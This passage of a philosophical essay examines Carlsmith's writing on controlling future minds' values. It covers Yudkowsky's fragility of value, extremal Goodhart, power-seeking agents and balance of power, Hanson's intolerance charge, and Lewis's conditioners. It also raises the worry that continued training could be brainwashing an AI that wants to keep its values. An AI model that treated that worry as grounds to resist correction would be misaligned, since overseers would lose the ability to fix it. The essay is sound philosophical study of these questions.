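They think partiality gives much less support to a general ban on enhancement. It gives no objection to treatments that extend life or help people cooperate, because these may carry on what people value in being human. It also doesn't count against change that is slow enough. They compare the species to an old woman who remembers nothing of being eight, but remembers being forty, and at forty remembered being eight. This chain of memories makes her the same person. In the same way, humanity could change completely without breaking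 its shared history.

Suppose, then, that people arrive at the life of the Merged over thirty generations, each sharing a little more memory than the one before. Partiality for humanity might give no grounds for objecting at any stage, although it would count heavily against creating the same society overnight. But Ruth would still object, because she minds that the Merged can't keep a memory to themselves, however slowly they got there. Her criticism is separate from her partiality, and only the criticism explains what is wrong with the Merged.

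Pugh and colleagues admit that their account needs more defence than they give it. They draw on theories of partiality by Scheffler and the philosopher John Cottingham, who both doubt that the species is a proper object of partiality. If Scheffler and Cottingham are right, even this weak reason may be the prejudice that Peter Singer said it was.

### If every small difference ruined a future

Some people who want to control the values of future minds argue, without appealing to loyalty, that a future run by slightly wrong values would be almost worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that human value is *fragile* in this sense. Minds that never got bored might replay a single best experience for ever, and minds with no wish for contact with reality might live inside machines that feed them pleasant illusions.

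One reason is *extremal Goodhart*, a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Suppose one goal is right and another is slightly wrong. In familiar situations, pursuing either leads to much the same choices. But a very powerful agent pursuing the slightly wrong goal will search through possibilities far outside the familiar ones, where the two goals may no longer agree. The option it ranks highest may then be no better, by the right goal, than one picked at random.

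Carlsmith asks what happens when we apply Yudkowsky's reasoning to human beings. Several of his friends think endless repetition of an ideal experience would be fine, and some would be happy with the illusions. If they would still think so after reflection, then by this reasoning they would ruin the future too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about nearly everything in daily life. But with unlimited power, one might fill the universe with bliss and the other might empty it. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions over slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. A critic who fears every difference in values therefore ends up trusting only her present self.

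If Ruth thought that any departure from her values would be a disaster, she would have had to distrust the friend from the crowded house, and to prevent her own change of mind about solitude. To reach that point she would need roughly five assumptions, and she could reject any of them:

1. Sufficiently capable agents seek power. She could deny that they all do, since an agent might care about something and also accept limits on what it may do to get it.
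2. Somebody will push the whole future as hard as possible towards a single goal. She could deny this if many people with different goals will keep one another in check, or if most people's wishes for themselves are eventually satisfied.
3. Slightly different values come far apart under this pressure. Carlsmith says defenders of this assumption need to explain when and why it happens. Katja Grace points out that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but that computer systems trained on pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. The errors that would be fatal may not be the ones that occur.
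4. When values come apart, nearly everything of worth disappears. She could think that a universe of repeated bliss would be a sad waste and still far better than one full of paperclips. Carlsmith says he is no fan of the illusion machines but would pay a lot to have them instead of paperclips.
5. Reflection does not bring people back together, because no moral facts guide it. She could be a realist, or she could expect people with similar brains and bodies to agree in the end. Carlsmith warns that this agreement is a convenient prediction that nobody has yet defended.

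The assumption that one agent will control everything seems the best one to attack. People have never had identical values, but they have lived together partly because laws, rivals and shared customs keep anyone from gaining absolute power. Carlsmith therefore thinks that much of the problem is about the balance of power. But he warns that a world divided among many powerful agents, each indifferent to human beings, would be no safer for us than a world with one. People who care about decent treatment therefore need enough power to protect it.

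A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay argued that if every new agent with different values made the world worse for us, population growth would be a threat, since each newborn will have its own values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet hardly anyone believes they would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion. The reader allowed that the argument would not hold if the newcomers were warlike or formed a bloc against us.

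For Ruth, then, whether the Merged would share the world with other kinds of people matters more than how closely their values match hers. Solitude would survive somewhere if they lived beside private people, but not if they were the only people left.

### Hanson's charge and Carlsmith's answer

Robin Hanson's complaint about an evolved fear of strangers is also a charge of intolerance. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that people who hear that AIs may become very capable and very unlike us want to control these "others", and that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong as words for this attitude. Hanson also thinks the best single explanation of why people disagree about the danger is how much they "other" the AIs.

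Someone who learns that she fears strangers should check her reasons, but they may be good. Even if she is nervous around every stranger, she may still be right to lock the door against one who has threatened to burn her house down. Hanson's explanation covers people who fear AIs merely for being different. To answer someone who fears that AIs will kill people, he has to argue about what AIs are likely to do.

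Carlsmith takes the charge seriously anyway. In a passage quoted in the *1-page outline of Carlsmith’s otherness and control series*, he credits Hanson with connecting unease about controlling future people's values to the control of AIs' values. He answers first that our values include tolerance, pluralism and a willingness to help people who want different things, so someone who judges by them already has reasons not to force them on everyone.

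This is a good answer to people who think that judging by one's own values must lead to conquest. But it depends on which values one happens to have. A Spartan judging by his own values would have had much less reason for restraint. Ruth's tolerance is as accidental in origin as her other values, so the standpoint reply allows her to act on it but doesn't guarantee that other judges will be tolerant.

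Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man*, doubts that pointing to our tolerance is enough, and he takes up a harder version of the worry from C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar. Lewis imagined a generation that gains the power to decide what all its descendants will value, and he called its rulers the conditioners. He thought that teachers who believe in an objective morality pass on something that binds them as well as their pupils, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. Teachers who don't can only shape their pupils to suit themselves, as a poultry-keeper does with his birds. Lewis concluded that without objective values, all such influence is tyranny.

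If Lewis were right, a person who doubts objective values could not raise a child without tyrannising it. Carlsmith considers the rule that we should influence people only in ways their own values would endorse, but this rule fails for young children, who don't yet have settled values. A parent teaching a toddler to share can't first check whether the child's values favour sharing. Carlsmith calls a child something between a lump of clay and a finished agent, and thinks adults are partly clay too.

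Carlsmith also rejects the idea that our makers' freedom in choosing us leaves us with less of our own. Suppose he can create one of two people, and he picks Bob, who loves joy, because he foresees that Bob will use a powerful machine to make joy and not paperclips. Bob thinks it over and makes joy. On Carlsmith's view, Bob has still chosen freely, because nobody forced him and he acted on what he cares about. If you learned tomorrow that some powerful being had created you because of the values you would have, you would be just as able to quit your job as you are today.

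This works for Bob, but the same reasoning seems to make the Contented Servants free, since they can leave and do what they love. Carlsmith recognizes that a creator can do wrong even if the beings he creates are free. He thinks a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself might well be a tyrant. So Ruth should not base her case against the Servants' makers on the claim that the Servants lack free will. She can instead object to what the makers wanted the Servants for, and to any steps they took to keep the Servants from questioning it.

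Carlsmith adds that the ethics of imposing values doesn't depend much on whether moral truths exist. Even if there were a single true morality, it would be wrong to hold people down and rewrite their brains until they accepted it. Someone who doesn't believe in moral truths can still welcome a thought experiment that might change her mind and object to brain surgery with the same aim.

He does allow some exceptions. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him with a dart that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks we may shoot. But he thinks a law-abiding neighbour who loves paperclips and stacks boxes of them in her yard should be treated quite differently, however odd her values are. The dart is justified because the Nazi is about to commit murder, not because his values differ from ours.

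### Disapproving, declining to create and overriding

Ruth can disapprove of a society without doing anything about it. She only has to make a judgment that she is willing to reconsider. She disapproves of the Merged's inability to withhold a memory, but not of the Merged themselves. In the case of the Contented Servants, she disapproves mainly of their makers. She disapproves of very little in the Wider Circle, although its members disapprove of her.

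People need a stronger reason to refuse to create someone, though not a very strong one. A couple may decide against having a child because they like quiet weekends, though that would be a dreadful reason to neglect a child they already had. Likewise, Ruth may decline to help create the Merged because she loves a way of life in which people have secrets, even if she suspects that the Merged would be happier. Her choice is partial, but it is hard to see whom it wrongs.

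The case is different if Ruth declines to help create the Wider Circle because its members would despise her for eating pork. Members who never exist have no complaint, but the animals they would have protected are actual animals, and they suffer. Ruth would be using the freedom to decline as a cover for her own interests, and her preference would be parochial in the bad sense.

She has several reasons besides her view of servitude to refuse to create the Contented Servants. Carlsmith lists ways creators can go wrong. The new people may resent existing or having the values they were given. Their creators may owe them rights and resources and fail to provide them. Other people may reasonably object, and the creators may come to regret the values they chose. The Servants' makers have designed them not to feel resentment, but the other problems could still arise.

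If Ruth refused, she would still influence the future, because she would leave later people's values to nature or to other designers. Carlsmith thinks this is often wise, but not always. Nature also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps, and other people are only agents like her.

Refusing to create the Merged herself is also different from stopping a neighbour who wants to create them. She would be overriding the plans of someone who already exists, and her fondness for secrets is no longer a good enough reason. She would have to show that his project wrongs someone, or persuade enough of her fellow citizens through a process that gives him a fair hearing.

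Once the Merged exist, they resemble the woman with the paperclips. They live peacefully, and Ruth has no more right to give them private minds against their will than they have to take hers. She could invent a way to keep a memory private and offer it to any of them who asked. If they began to merge unwilling outsiders, she could defend the victims, by force if nothing else worked.

Their children are a harder case. The Merged would add a baby's memories to the common stock before the baby could have an opinion. Ruth can't object just because nobody asked the baby, since nobody asked her own children whether they wanted to learn to share. But she can object that an adult who learned to share can later become selfish, while an adult Merged person can never withdraw. It seems reasonable for her to ask the Merged to make the procedure reversible. It is much less clear that she would be justified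 in forcing them, because parents in her society also do many things to their children that no one can undo.

Ruth thinks the Contented Servants should never have existed, but that doesn't justify freeing them by changing what they want. The Servants threaten nobody, so she has no excuse like the one for the dart. She would be rewriting the minds of people who want to stay as they are, to make them more like her. She can instead act against the rulers and stop them from creating more Servants, while leaving the living Servants' minds alone. The Servants would still have reason to complain if she took away the people they love to serve, so the arrangement might have to last until the living Servants die.

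Carlsmith draws a similar line for AI systems, in case some of them matter morally. He worries that training might become brainwashing by continuing to alter a system that already has values it wants to keep. He thinks it may be permissible to alter such a system so that it respects the basic rules that let everyone live together, especially if no other safe method is available. But he sees it as a different matter to keep altering the system against its wishes once those rules are secure, to make it an ideal servant.

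The rule that we may override violence but must tolerate mere difference is hard to apply neutrally to the Wider Circle. Suppose they live in the same country as people like Ruth. When they look at a slaughterhouse, they see something like the man who is about to kill the children, while Ruth sees a farmer whose values differ from theirs. Whether the farmer is committing violence or merely disagreeing depends on whether the rule protects pigs, and each side can answer that only from its own values.

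So if Ruth would shoot the dart, she can't object to the Wider Circle just because they are imposing their values. She has to argue that they are wrong about pigs. She can also hold them to the part of the rule that doesn't depend on that argument. If closing the slaughterhouse is enough to save the animals, the Wider Circle don't need to change what the farmer thinks.
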